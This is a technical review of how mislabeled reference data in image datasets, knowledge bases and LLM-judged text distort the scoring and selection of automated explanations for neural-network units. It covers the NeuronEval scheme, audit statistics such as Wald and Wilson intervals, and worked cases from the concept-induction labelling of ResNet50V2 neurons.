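# How mislabeled reference data distort automated explanations of neural networks

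## How explanations are made and scored, and where labels enter

Automated interpretability uses software to attach short descriptions, in ordinary language, to the internal parts of a neural network. Training forms these parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task. Because no one designs them by hand, researchers have to work out afterwards what each part contributes. They mostly do this by feeding the network many inputs, noting which ones the part responds to, and describing the pattern in words.

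A unit is any part of a network that responds to an input with a single number, called its activation. Units in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) include single neurons, channels of an image network (one filter applied across the whole image), directions in activation space (weighted sums of neurons) and features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an add-on network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input.

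A unit's explanation is usually a phrase. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical results for language models. Some methods for image networks produce logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", or weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. For language models, another language model usually writes the phrase after reading text fragments that most activated the unit. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, GPT-4o-mini writes the default explanations, and some features also have explanations by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026).

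Such a phrase is a guess from a handful of examples, and many guesses are poor. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or better out of 1. One reason is polysemanticity, which means that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no short phrase fits it. Another is that the procedure is unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model writing the explanation and the wording of the explanation, and found that choices like these account for most of the variance in the scores. Anyone who uses the phrase, for example to tell what a network has detected in an image, needs some evidence that it is right.

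### The common scheme

Most methods for getting that evidence share one structure. Oikarinen and colleagues call it NeuronEval and fitted 19 published evaluation methods for vision and language into it. It works as follows.

1. Choose a probing dataset and run every input through the network. Write down the unit's activation on each one. The resulting list is the activation vector, *a*.
2. For a candidate concept such as "lizard", write down for each input whether the concept is present: 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a fraction if the raters disagree. This is the concept vector, *c*, and its entries are the reference labels.
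3. Compute a score *s*(*a*, *c*) that measures how well the two lists match. Do this for every candidate and keep the concept with the highest score.
4. Score the chosen concept again on inputs that played no part in choosing it. Otherwise the explanation may only fit the quirks of the first set.

Many scores need binary values for both the unit's activations and the concept labels. The usual approach is to turn activations into activation labels by counting a unit as active on, say, the top 5% of its activations and inactive on the rest, and to round fractional concept labels at one half.

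Pipelines for language models follow the same plan, except that a model writes the candidate concept instead of picking it from a list, and a judge model supplies the concept vector by reading the description and predicting where the unit fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two systems that dominate practice. OpenAI's system has GPT-4 simulate the activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) and correlates the simulated values with the real ones. Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, costs about 150 times less, largely because the judge's task is easier. According to EleutherAI, the judge sees a shuffled handful of texts, only some of which activate the feature, and uses the explanation to predict which ones do.

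*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles for writing explanations and another for testing them, about 500,000 tokens each. Two language models each write descriptions and test the other's. This guards against a model favouring its own phrasing, but a judge can still misread a text, which puts a wrong reference label into the concept vector. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) complain that the method makes it hard to separate the quality of the unit from the quality of the explaining and judging, and label errors make this harder still.

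### Four scores on six animals

Oikarinen and colleagues compare scores on a toy case. The probing dataset has six pictures, in this order: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. An imaginary "pet neuron" fires only on the first three, so its activation vector is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that carry the concept label. Precision is the share of concept-labelled inputs on which the unit is active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are active or labelled. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the activations and labels, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and needs no threshold because it uses raw activations.

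| Explanation | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" gets a perfect recall score although it is far too broad, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision scores although they are too narrow. "Pet" scores highest on both IoU and correlation. (The correlation for "animal" is undefined because a label that never varies has a standard deviation of zero.) Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to build general tests that delete or add labels at random and check whether a score drops.

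The weakness of recall matters in practice because the most common human evaluation measures only recall. Raters see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits them.

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Suppose the labeller fails to mark the cat as a pet. The vector for "pet" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the same as the vector for "dog", so any score computed from these vectors would rate the two explanations the same. If the labeller instead wrongly marks the bear as a pet, recall stays at 1 while precision and IoU fall to 0.75 and correlation to 0.71, even though the neuron and the explanation have not changed.

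### A warning about the words "recall" and "precision"

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) swap the meanings of precision and recall in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so their recall is the share of concept images that activate the unit, which is precision in the table above. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a predictor of the unit. They call the choice arbitrary and note that the literature is split. IoU and correlation are the same under either convention.

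Mixing up the directions can lead to mistakes, including one in the same paper. Dalal and colleagues found that 12.4% of images without a buffet drove their "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum activation. They then wrongly infer that, if this figure holds up, a "buffet" reading at that level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a buffet and the neuron fires on all 50. It also fires on about 118 of the other 950, so about 70% of its detections are false. The share of false detections depends on the concept's prevalence (the share of inputs that truly contain it), which the 12.4% figure doesn't take into account.

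### Where reference labels come from

We cannot directly observe whether a concept is present in an input, so a person or an automated method has to supply the labels. These sources differ a good deal.

- Annotated datasets. Broden has concept labels pixel by pixel, ADE20K lists the objects in more than 27,000 images of scenes, and ImageNet's 1,000-class version gives each image one class. One class per image is a thin record: Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, show a picture filed under "computer mouse" in which objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes are visible. Anyone who reads the missing labels as "absent" gets 11 false negatives from one photograph.
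- Paid raters, often on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had nine raters label each input for clear-cut concepts such as "lizard" and measured an error rate of 13%. The yardstick was ImageNet's own labels, so some of those errors may belong to ImageNet.
- Other models. CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well a text matches an image, can label a whole dataset cheaply. Language models do the same for text.
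- Prompts and search words. Some methods generate images of a concept and count an image as positive because the prompt named it. The negatives are then ordinary images from a dataset, and some of those contain the concept too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a concept vector is missing labels by construction.
- Published explanations. The vision method MILAN used descriptions written by Mechanical Turk workers as the "correct" answers and scored new descriptions by their similarity to them. *SAEExplainer* used Neuronpedia's default explanations as training data. Here the reference label is itself somebody's explanation of the unit, and Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many real neurons have a single correct one.

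### Three entry points for error

The pipeline in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* includes every step where a mistake can enter. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used it to explain the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that classifies scenes such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, they collected the ADE20K images that activated it strongly and those that barely activated it. A program then used concept induction, which here meant searching a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia for a description that covers the first group and excludes the second. For neuron 1, it returned "cross_walk".

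Activation labels were assigned first. An image was a positive example if it reached at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation and a negative example if it reached 20% or less. Images in between were excluded. Although the activations are exact, the cut-offs are a choice, and because both depend on the maximum, a single outlier image can shift them.

The concept labels are ADE20K's lists of objects, so the search treats any unlisted object as absent. In their follow-up on error margins, Dalal and colleagues found the ADE20K annotations too incomplete for their purpose and paid Mechanical Turk workers to add missing ones to 1,050 images.

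Errors can also enter through the background knowledge, which here is the class hierarchy and the links from objects to its classes. The program linked each object to the class whose name matched exactly. Name matching cannot distinguish a crane that is a bird from a crane that is a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each, as Kisel and colleagues note. A wrong link or a wrong subclass relation in the hierarchy affects every image with that object.

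The test on new images introduces new concept labels, which can also be wrong. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and ran 186 of the results through the network. Neuron 1 fired on 165 of them (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the images found with other keywords. They accepted the label because the rate exceeded their 80% threshold. But the search word served as the reference label, and one of the "crosswalk" images on which the neuron did not fire shows mostly sky and a road sign rather than the crossing. This image still counts as a failure of the explanation. Similarly, a street photo found with another keyword counts as having no crosswalk even if it shows one.

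### Kinds of label error

The damage that labelling errors do depends on their pattern as well as their rate. The following distinctions come from research on training classifiers with noisy labels, and Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) set them out clearly in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. For yes/no labels, the main quantities are the false-positive rate α, which is the share of inputs without the concept that are labelled as having it, and the false-negative rate β, which is the share of inputs with the concept that are labelled as lacking it.

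Symmetric error flips "present" and "absent" with the same probability η, so α = β = η. For example, a distracted rater might click the wrong box on 13% of images, whatever they show. Equal rates can still produce unequal numbers of mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, this rater correctly labels 87 of them, misses 13, and wrongly marks 1,287 other images as showing one.

In class-conditional error, α and β differ, but every input within a group is equally likely to be mislabeled. For example, an annotator listing the objects in a kitchen almost never lists a kettle that isn't there but often misses one that is, so α is near zero and β is large. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two rates to add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, inputs without the concept are as likely to be labeled "present"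 as inputs with it, so the labels carry no information.

Systematic error depends on the particular input or concept. Kisel and colleagues found, for example, that every image in the "canoe" class of ImageNet's validation set shows a kayak. A unit that responds to kayaks would look like a canoe unit on that set, while a genuine canoe unit would fire on none of the images labelled "canoe". Collecting more images in the same way would repeat the mistake. Difficult images can have a similar effect. Islam and colleagues degraded images in controlled ways, for instance by adding specks to a handwritten 5 until it resembled an 8, and had a pool of classifiers label them. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels then failed in ways that did not appear under a comparable amount of noise from fallible raters. An error rate is therefore not very informative without a description of how the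 errors are distributed.

These definitions all assume that a correct label exists, which is sometimes false. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class is meant for striped domestic cats but contains tigers. Those labels are wrong and can be fixed by relabelling, since tigers have their own class. "Laptop" and "notebook" are also separate classes, but their definitions overlap and people now use the words interchangeably. Neither label can sensibly be called an error for a given picture, so α and β have no clear meaning there.

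Counting disagreements is not enough to separate labeling errors from legitimate variation. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgments on whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained each label they gave, and each label and its explanation were then judged for validity. A label that fails this check is an error, while two different labels that both pass are legitimate variation. The NeuronEval scheme can represent such variation because an entry of the concept vector can be the fraction of raters who see the concept. Rounding that fraction at one half discards this information, so an input that split the raters 5 to 4 counts the same as one on which all nine agreed.

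## How often datasets and knowledge bases are wrong

Wikidata, the fact database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, holds about 1.5 billion statements, according to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024). At 25 seconds each, a common planning figure for fact-checking, one person working office hours would need about 5,000 years to check them all. Auditors therefore check a random sample of items, which are labels in an image dataset and facts in a knowledge base. Each fact consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, birth year, 1961". Experts or paid raters judge each sampled item right or wrong. The auditors then report the share that was right, along with an interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true share given the random variation between samples.

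In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) criticize dataset builders for usually checking only a small subset of labels without justifying its size. When the only question is whether a batch of labels is good enough, they recommend acceptance sampling, which means inspecting a set number of labels and accepting the batch if the errors stay under a limit. This can halve the number of inspections for the same statistical guarantees, but it doesn't estimate the batch's error rate.

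### The Wald and Wilson intervals

Suppose checkers judge *n* facts and find a share *p̂* of them correct. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

*p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The part after the ± is the margin of error. To plan an audit, set the margin and solve for *n*. For an accuracy of about 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 facts. At 50% accuracy the same margin takes 384 facts, and at 90% accuracy a margin of one point takes about 3,457.

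The size of the knowledge base doesn't appear in the formula. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, tested this by simulating audits at around 90% accuracy. They needed 107 checks on average for a set of 1,860 facts and 122 for an artificial set of 101 million. (Both averages are below 138 because the simulated auditors stopped as soon as the margin reached five points, and samples with few errors get there early.)

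The Wald interval fails when accuracy is close to 100%, as it tends to be in carefully curated data. To show how, Marchesin and Silvello picked three samples from their simulations with a true accuracy of 90%.

| Sample | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 correct | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 53 of 55 correct | 91.6% to 101.2% | 87.7% to 99.0% |
| 126 of 140 correct | 85.2% to 94.8% | 83.9% to 93.9% |

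With no errors in the sample, *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) and the margin of error are both zero, and the auditor reports perfect accuracy with complete certainty. With two errors in 55, the interval runs past 100% and still misses the true accuracy. On a sample of the knowledge base YAGO, which is 99% accurate, Wald intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 20% of the time. The coverage was this low because the simulated audits could stop after 30 facts, and at 99% accuracy a sample of 30 has no errors about 74% of the time. On a sample from another knowledge base, NELL, at 91% accuracy, the intervals contained the true value 82% of the time.

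The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the spread from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed share. It consists of every accuracy *p* for which *p̂* lies within *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. Solving for *p* gives

centre = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

The centre of a Wilson interval is shifted towards 50%, and its width never shrinks to zero. On both YAGO and NELL, Wilson intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. They required a few more checks, about 9% more on NELL and 23% more on YAGO.

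### Cluster sampling

In a simple random sample, nearly every fact is about a new subject, so a checker spends much of the time identifying subjects. The usual assumption is that identifying a subject takes 45 seconds and checking a fact takes 25. Two-stage cluster sampling reduces the identification time. The auditor picks subjects at random, with a probability proportional to how many facts each one has, and checks at most three to five facts about each. The average of the subjects' accuracies then estimates the accuracy of the whole knowledge base. In *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, Marchesin and Silvello (2025) report simulated audits of DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, in which cluster sampling required more facts than simple random sampling (222 against 182) but less time (2.55 hours against 3.45).

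Facts about one subject tend to be right or wrong together, so three facts about one person carry less information than three facts about three people. The design effect measures this loss as 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of facts checked per subject and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.25 it is 1.5, so 300 checked facts provide as much information as 200 independent ones. Auditors who skip this correction can get confidence intervals that are much too narrow. Errors in image labels can cluster in the same way, for example when one careless rater labels hundreds of pictures in a sitting.

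Sampling links in clusters may require checking many more of them than simple random sampling would. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) estimated the accuracy of 11,184 links that software had made between phrases in biomedical abstracts and standard concepts. They grouped identical phrases into clusters and, after checking 2,749 links, put the accuracy at 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points. By the Wald formula, a simple random sample of about 134 links would have given the same margin. Identical phrases often get identical links, which may explain part of the difference in sample size, but with at most five links per cluster it can't explain all of it.

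### Credible intervals

The method that produces a 95% confidence interval is designed so that, over many repeated audits, 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Most auditors run only one audit and want to know how likely its interval is to contain the true accuracy, so Marchesin and Silvello recommend Bayesian credible intervals. The auditor starts with a prior, Beta(*a*, *b*), in which *a* and *b* act like earlier counts of correct and incorrect facts. If *k* of *n* checked facts are correct, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Any range that holds 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval, and given the prior, the true accuracy lies in it with 95% probability.

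Many ranges contain 95% of the probability, and the choice among them matters near 100%. If all 30 sampled facts are correct and the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely (*a* = *b* = 1), the shortest 95% interval runs from 90.8% to 100%. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end gives 88.8% to 99.9%, which excludes the most probable value, 100%. Even the shortest interval can miss the true accuracy. If it is 90%, this interval just misses it, and about 4% of samples at that accuracy start with 30 correct facts.

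A well-informed prior can greatly reduce the number of facts an audit has to check. Marchesin and Silvello cut the DBpedia audit from 222 checks to 63 by using two priors based on similar knowledge bases with accuracies of 80% and 90%. But each prior has the same weight as 100 checked facts, even though nobody checked them. If the similar knowledge bases differ too much in accuracy from the one being audited, the interval will be narrow but wrong.

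### When the checkers are wrong

All of these intervals reflect only sampling error. If the checkers misjudge facts, a larger sample narrows the intervals but doesn't correct those mistakes.

Replacing human checkers with language models is risky so far, because the models can either overestimate or underestimate a knowledge base's accuracy. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, asked four open models to judge facts from memory. On a DBpedia sample that human annotators had found 85% accurate, DeepSeek-V3 accepted only 52% of the true facts and rejected 82% of the false ones, which gives an estimated accuracy of 47%. By contrast, Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024), in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, found that language models overestimated DBpedia's accuracy.

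The 2026 paper avoids this problem by using the models' verdicts only to sort subjects into groups of similar apparent reliability. Humans then check a sample from each group. A bad verdict makes the grouping less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. On real knowledge bases, this method cut costs by 11% to 54%.

### Estimates for knowledge bases

The accuracy figures that researchers reuse most are old. The 99% figure for YAGO is based on 1,386 facts, and the 91% figure for NELL is based on 1,860 facts about sports. The 85% figure for DBpedia is based on 9,344 facts from its 2015 release, each judged by at least three lay workers.

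**DBpedia.** The newest large study, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026), has much wider coverage, with about 600,000 facts on some 11,000 subjects. However, it checks only whether the types in each fact are consistent, not whether the fact is true. The property "birth place", for instance, should have an animal (which includes people) as its subject and a place as its value. The study labels a fact invalid if a recorded type contradicts the expected one, valid if the types match, and "possibly valid" if a type is missing.

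For 1,000 important subjects, taken from a list of articles that every Wikipedia should have, an average of 86% of the facts showed no contradiction, but only 13% were positively valid. Most of the gap comes from properties that don't specify an expected type. Both averages give 12 subject categories equal weight, so the 171 facts on measurements count as much as the 63,891 on geography. Weighting by the number of facts gives about 83% and 34%. For randomly chosen subjects, the averages were 86% and 43%.

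None of these numbers measures accuracy. DBpedia lists "Baghdad" as an occupation of the medieval physician Ibn al-Tilmidh, and the type check catches that error. But it would accept "Baghdad" as his birthplace wherever he was born, because Baghdad is a place. The check also rejects some true facts, such as Parker Dam being on the Colorado River, which it marks invalid because the property expects a "place" and DBpedia records the dam as a "dam".

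Wikidata classifies entries through two relations, "instance of" (Paris is an instance of a city) and "subclass of" (cities are a subclass of settlements). Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, tested entries against a strict rule that a class may not also be an instance of another real-world class. They drew five samples of 100 entries from each of six domains. In most domains, at least 40% of the entries had structural faults, and in fields such as genetics and geography, 80% to nearly 100% did.

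Many of these entries may be harmless. "Granny Smith" could reasonably be both a subclass of apple and an instance of an apple cultivar, but the rule forbids it. Zhao and Takeda say it would be wrong to call all such entries errors. They also found subclass links that place a class under a much broader parent than it should have, but the 40% does not measure how common those are. Violations of a different rule are much rarer. Adam and Kliegr cite a 2024 estimate that 0.24% of Wikidata statements, more than a million, have several values and lack a mandatory qualifier. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many statements are false.

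In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to match 1.7 billion Wikidata statements with passages from 316 language editions of Wikipedia. An audit of 4,200 matches found 92.1% correct (95% interval 91.3% to 92.9%). A match counts as correct if the passage expresses the statement, even when both give the same wrong birth year. The interval may be too narrow. The sample was clustered by page, but the interval is as wide as a Wilson interval for 4,200 independent items, so it seems not to account for the design effect.

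Missing matches were more common than wrong ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that their rules missed 24% of the matches they should have found, and 36% in the least-covered languages. Miss rates were highest for dates and relationships, often because the passage paraphrased the fact.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a knowledge base of 38.4 million facts built entirely from a language model's answers. Humans checked 200 random facts against web evidence and rated 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest in between. An automated judge with web access rated 92.8% of 1,000 facts true and 0.5% false. These are good results for data with no human source, but 200 facts is a small sample. The four facts that humans rated false give a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5%, or 0.3 to 1.9 million false facts in the whole collection.

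When Hu and colleagues hid the description of each fact's subject from the automated judge, the share of facts rated true fell to 80% and the share rated false rose to 7.7%. A bare name is often ambiguous, and a judge that confuses Munich the city with Munich the film will reject a correct fact. The construction process also made errors when it treated two different names as meaning the same thing, and was wrong in 9% of the sampled cases.

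### Estimates for image datasets

The best-known measurement for ImageNet dates from 2021. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had an algorithm flag suspicious labels among the 50,000 validation images and paid raters to look at those. The raters confirmed 2,916 errors, just under 6%. Nobody looked at the labels that the algorithm passed, so the true rate is probably higher. (The paid raters make mistakes too, which pushes the estimate in an unknown direction.)

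The 6% also covers only wrong labels, not those missing because each image gets a single class. The missing labels may matter more for testing explanations.

ADE20K labels whole scenes and so should omit fewer objects, but the evidence on its omissions is older and thinner. In *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* (2017), Zhou and colleagues had their annotator relabel 61 images after six months, and on average 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. This measures the annotator's consistency, not her accuracy, because an object she skipped both times counts as agreement. Counting pixels also understates missed small objects, since a spoon covers far fewer pixels than a wall. Dalal and colleagues paid workers to fill gaps in the labels, which is consistent with such omissions but doesn't give a rate of missing objects for the whole dataset.

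### Why a wrong subclass link is worse than a wrong fact

A wrong subclass link does more damage than a wrong fact about one image because it corrupts the labels of every image below it in the hierarchy.

A single wrong link can cause false positives for one concept and false negatives for another. Suppose a probing dataset has 10,000 images, of which 500 show animals and 1,000 show machines, including 300 that show construction cranes. If someone links "crane", the machine, to "bird", every crane image gets the labels "bird" and "animal" and loses the label "machine". Assuming no crane image also shows an animal, 800 images are now labeled "animal", and 300 of those labels (37.5%) are wrong. The false-positive rate α for "animal" rises from zero to 300/9,500, or about 3.2%. "Machine" loses 300 of its 1,000 images, a false-negative rate β of 30%. Above "bird", the crane images' labels become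 correct only at a class broad enough to include both birds and machines, such as "physical object".

An over-general link does less harm. If "kettle" is placed directly under "object" instead of under "kitchenware", kettles are missing from "kitchenware", but no class includes anything that doesn't belong there. Both errors are systematic, so adding 10,000 images adds about 300 more mislabelled cranes.

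Longer chains of links are more likely to contain an error. If each link is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten links is entirely right only 82% of the time. Shen and colleagues measured a similar decline in FactNet. Connections between facts that their rules derived directly were 95.3% correct, those one step further 91.8%, and those two steps further 88.2%. These connections were not subclass links, but the errors build up in the same way.

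Ordinary accuracy audits barely check subclass links. Marchesin and colleagues leave class definitions out of their 2026 audits and sample only facts about individual things. Including subclass links wouldn't help much, because Wikidata has about 4.9 million classes with roughly one such link each. These links make up around 0.3% of its statements, so a random sample of 138 statements would probably contain none. Anyone who takes concepts from a class hierarchy, as Dalal and colleagues did to explain neurons, would do better to check links in proportion to the number of inputs below them.

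### Average rates and individual concepts

The concepts in an explanation are mostly visible, everyday things rather than a random sample of a knowledge base. An average over millions of facts about football transfers and river lengths is therefore a poor guide to how often facts about these concepts are wrong. Results also vary widely between domains. In the DBpedia study, the share of positively valid facts for important subjects was 49% in geography and 0% in both technology and food.

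ImageNet's "canoe" class is an extreme case, because all 50 of its validation images are mislabeled pictures of kayaks. These errors add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate across the 50,000 validation images, but they leave anyone testing whether a unit detects canoes with no correctly labeled examples in that class.

Most knowledge-base audits check only the facts on record. They estimate the share of "present" labels that are wrong, which is neither α nor β, and they miss absent facts completely. For rare concepts, this share can be far larger than α. Suppose 1% of images contain a concept, the labels miss a fifth of those, and 5% of the "present" labels are wrong. Then α is only about 0.04%. If α itself were 5%, 86% of the "present" labels would be wrong. Someone who reads "5% errors" in a dataset's documentation and uses that figure as α could overstate α by a factor of more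 than 100.

A better audit would sample the concepts that the explanations use and check "present" and "absent" labels separately. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso moved toward this in 2024 by prioritizing the DBpedia facts that matter most to the task at hand. The work is manageable for a short list of concepts. If the labels for 50 concepts are about 90% accurate, estimating the accuracy of each concept's "present" labels to within five percentage points takes 50 × 138 = 6,900 checks, or about 48 hours at 25 seconds a check.

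## How label errors change the explanation that is chosen

A label error changes an explanation only if it changes which concept scores highest. That depends on how close the runner-up's score is and on where in the process the error enters. Concept induction is a good method for studying this because its published results include the score of every winning label and of many runners-up.

Dalal and colleagues trained ResNet50V2, a standard image network, on ten kinds of scene, and it classified 86% of the validation images correctly. They then recorded its activations on 1,370 ADE20K images. For each neuron, a program called ECII searched for the description that best separates the neuron's positive and negative images, and they tested that description on photos from Google Images. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never fired, so 50 received a label.

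### Errors in the activation labels

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, gives the values for neuron 1, the "cross_walk" neuron. Its maximum activation is 10.90, so the cut-offs are 8.72 for positive images (80% of the maximum) and 2.18 for negative ones (20%).

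If one image activates the neuron over 25% more strongly than any other, it alone reaches the upper cut-off of 80% of the maximum, so the positive set contains only that image. For example, a photo that activated neuron 1 at 14 would raise the cut-off to 11.2, above the old maximum. ECII would then look for a description of that one photo, and almost any unusual object in it would suffice.

If the cut-off is too low, it includes weak responses to general road scenery, and the label may change from "crosswalk" to "road". Even at 80%, according to the paper, some of neuron 1's positive images may not show a crosswalk. In that case, the label would fit only part of what the neuron responds to, even if the annotations were perfect.

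The paper describes its cut-offs as ad hoc. In an earlier exploration, the same team tried four other ways to split the images and found little difference, but the network was incompletely trained. They also used each neuron's 50 best labels together as search terms, so the test can't show whether the top label changed.

### Errors in matching objects to classes

A program that links objects to classes by name alone can confuse two meanings of a word, as neuron 36 shows. Its three best labels, "tap, crapper", "tap, shower_screen" and "crapper, throne", had the same score to three decimal places. "Throne" is slang for a toilet, which is presumably how it got into the annotations of bathroom photos, but exact matching doesn't distinguish this meaning from a monarch's chair.

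The same confusion affects the test on Google Images. Photos found with "crapper, throne" activated neuron 36 only 58% of the time, compared with 79% for photos found with other labels. GPT-4 suggested "Bathroom" for the same neuron, and 95% of bathroom photos activated it. The neuron does seem to respond to bathrooms, and the annotators may well have marked the toilets correctly, but the wrong sense of one word was enough to make the label look bad.

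### How ECII ranks the candidates

Sarker and Hitzler wrote ECII (*Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, 2018) because the established program, DL-Learner, was too slow for this kind of job. DL-Learner generates a candidate description, calls a reasoner (software that derives what follows logically from a knowledge base) to find which examples fit, then refines the candidate and checks again. A single run could take over two hours. ECII calls the reasoner only once, to list all the classes that the examples and their objects belong to. It then combines those classes with "and", "or" and "not", keeps the most accurate combinations at each stage and ranks the final candidates.

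Dalal and colleagues ranked them by coverage:

coverage = (positives with the concept + negatives without it) / (all positives and negatives)

Every winning label scored above 0.96, but photos matching some of these labels rarely or never activated the neuron. The label "paper_towels, jar" scored 0.999 for neuron 60, yet none of its 87 test photos activated that neuron. The label "plank, casserole" scored 0.998 for neuron 58, and 4% of its test photos activated that neuron.

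The likely reason is that negatives far outnumber positives; they had to be thinned out before they could be given to GPT-4. Suppose a neuron has 10 positives and 1,000 negatives. A description that fits no image at all is correct on every negative and scores 1,000/1,010, or 0.990. "Casserole", recorded in three positives and no negatives, scores 0.993. "Stove", recorded in all ten positives and 60 negatives, scores only 0.941. Coverage therefore favors rare objects, and the chosen description may fit only a minority of the images that activate the neuron.

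High scores also leave little room between candidate labels. For neuron 1, "cross_walk" scored 0.994 and "bushes, bush" scored 0.993. With at most 1,370 images, that gap is two images or fewer, so two or three annotation mistakes could have changed the chosen label from "cross_walk" to "bushes, bush". For neuron 50, "night_table" beat "pillow" by 0.972 to 0.966, a gap of at most nine images. But on the Google photos, 66% of night tables and 99% of pillows activated the neuron, so "pillow" was the better label.

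By default, ECII deletes every class that occurs in both the positive and the negative examples, which makes it far more sensitive to some errors than to others. This removes useless classes such as "object", but a single wrong label can also eliminate the right answer, which doesn't happen in learners built to tolerate noise. If an annotator misses a crosswalk in a positive image, "crosswalk" only loses coverage of that image, but if an annotator wrongly records one in a negative image, ECII deletes the class. With 1,000 crosswalk-free negatives and a false-positive rate α of 0.1%, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%. A real crosswalk in a negative image that the neuron did not respond to has the same effect, as does a wrong subclass link that puts a class on both sides.

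### Missing annotations

Annotators miss more objects than they invent, and they miss some kinds of object more than others. To see what this does, let *p* be the share of positive images that truly contain a concept and *q* the share of negative images that do. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the recorded shares are

α + (1 − α − β)*p* and α + (1 − α − β)*q*

The difference between the two is (1 − α − β)(*p* − *q*), so label errors multiply the contrast between positives and negatives by 1 − α − β. The contrast shrinks more for a concept that annotators often miss than for one they reliably record.

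Suppose a neuron detects kettles, and the program has 50 positive and 50 negative images. Kettles appear in 45 positives and 2 negatives, so "kettle" should have a coverage of 0.93. Stoves appear in 38 positives and 8 negatives, for a coverage of 0.80. If the annotators record every stove but only 60% of the kettles, "kettle" is left with 27 positives and 1 negative. Its coverage falls to 0.76, below that of "stove", so the program reports that the neuron detects stoves. Annotating more images in the same way would only increase confidence in this wrong answer.

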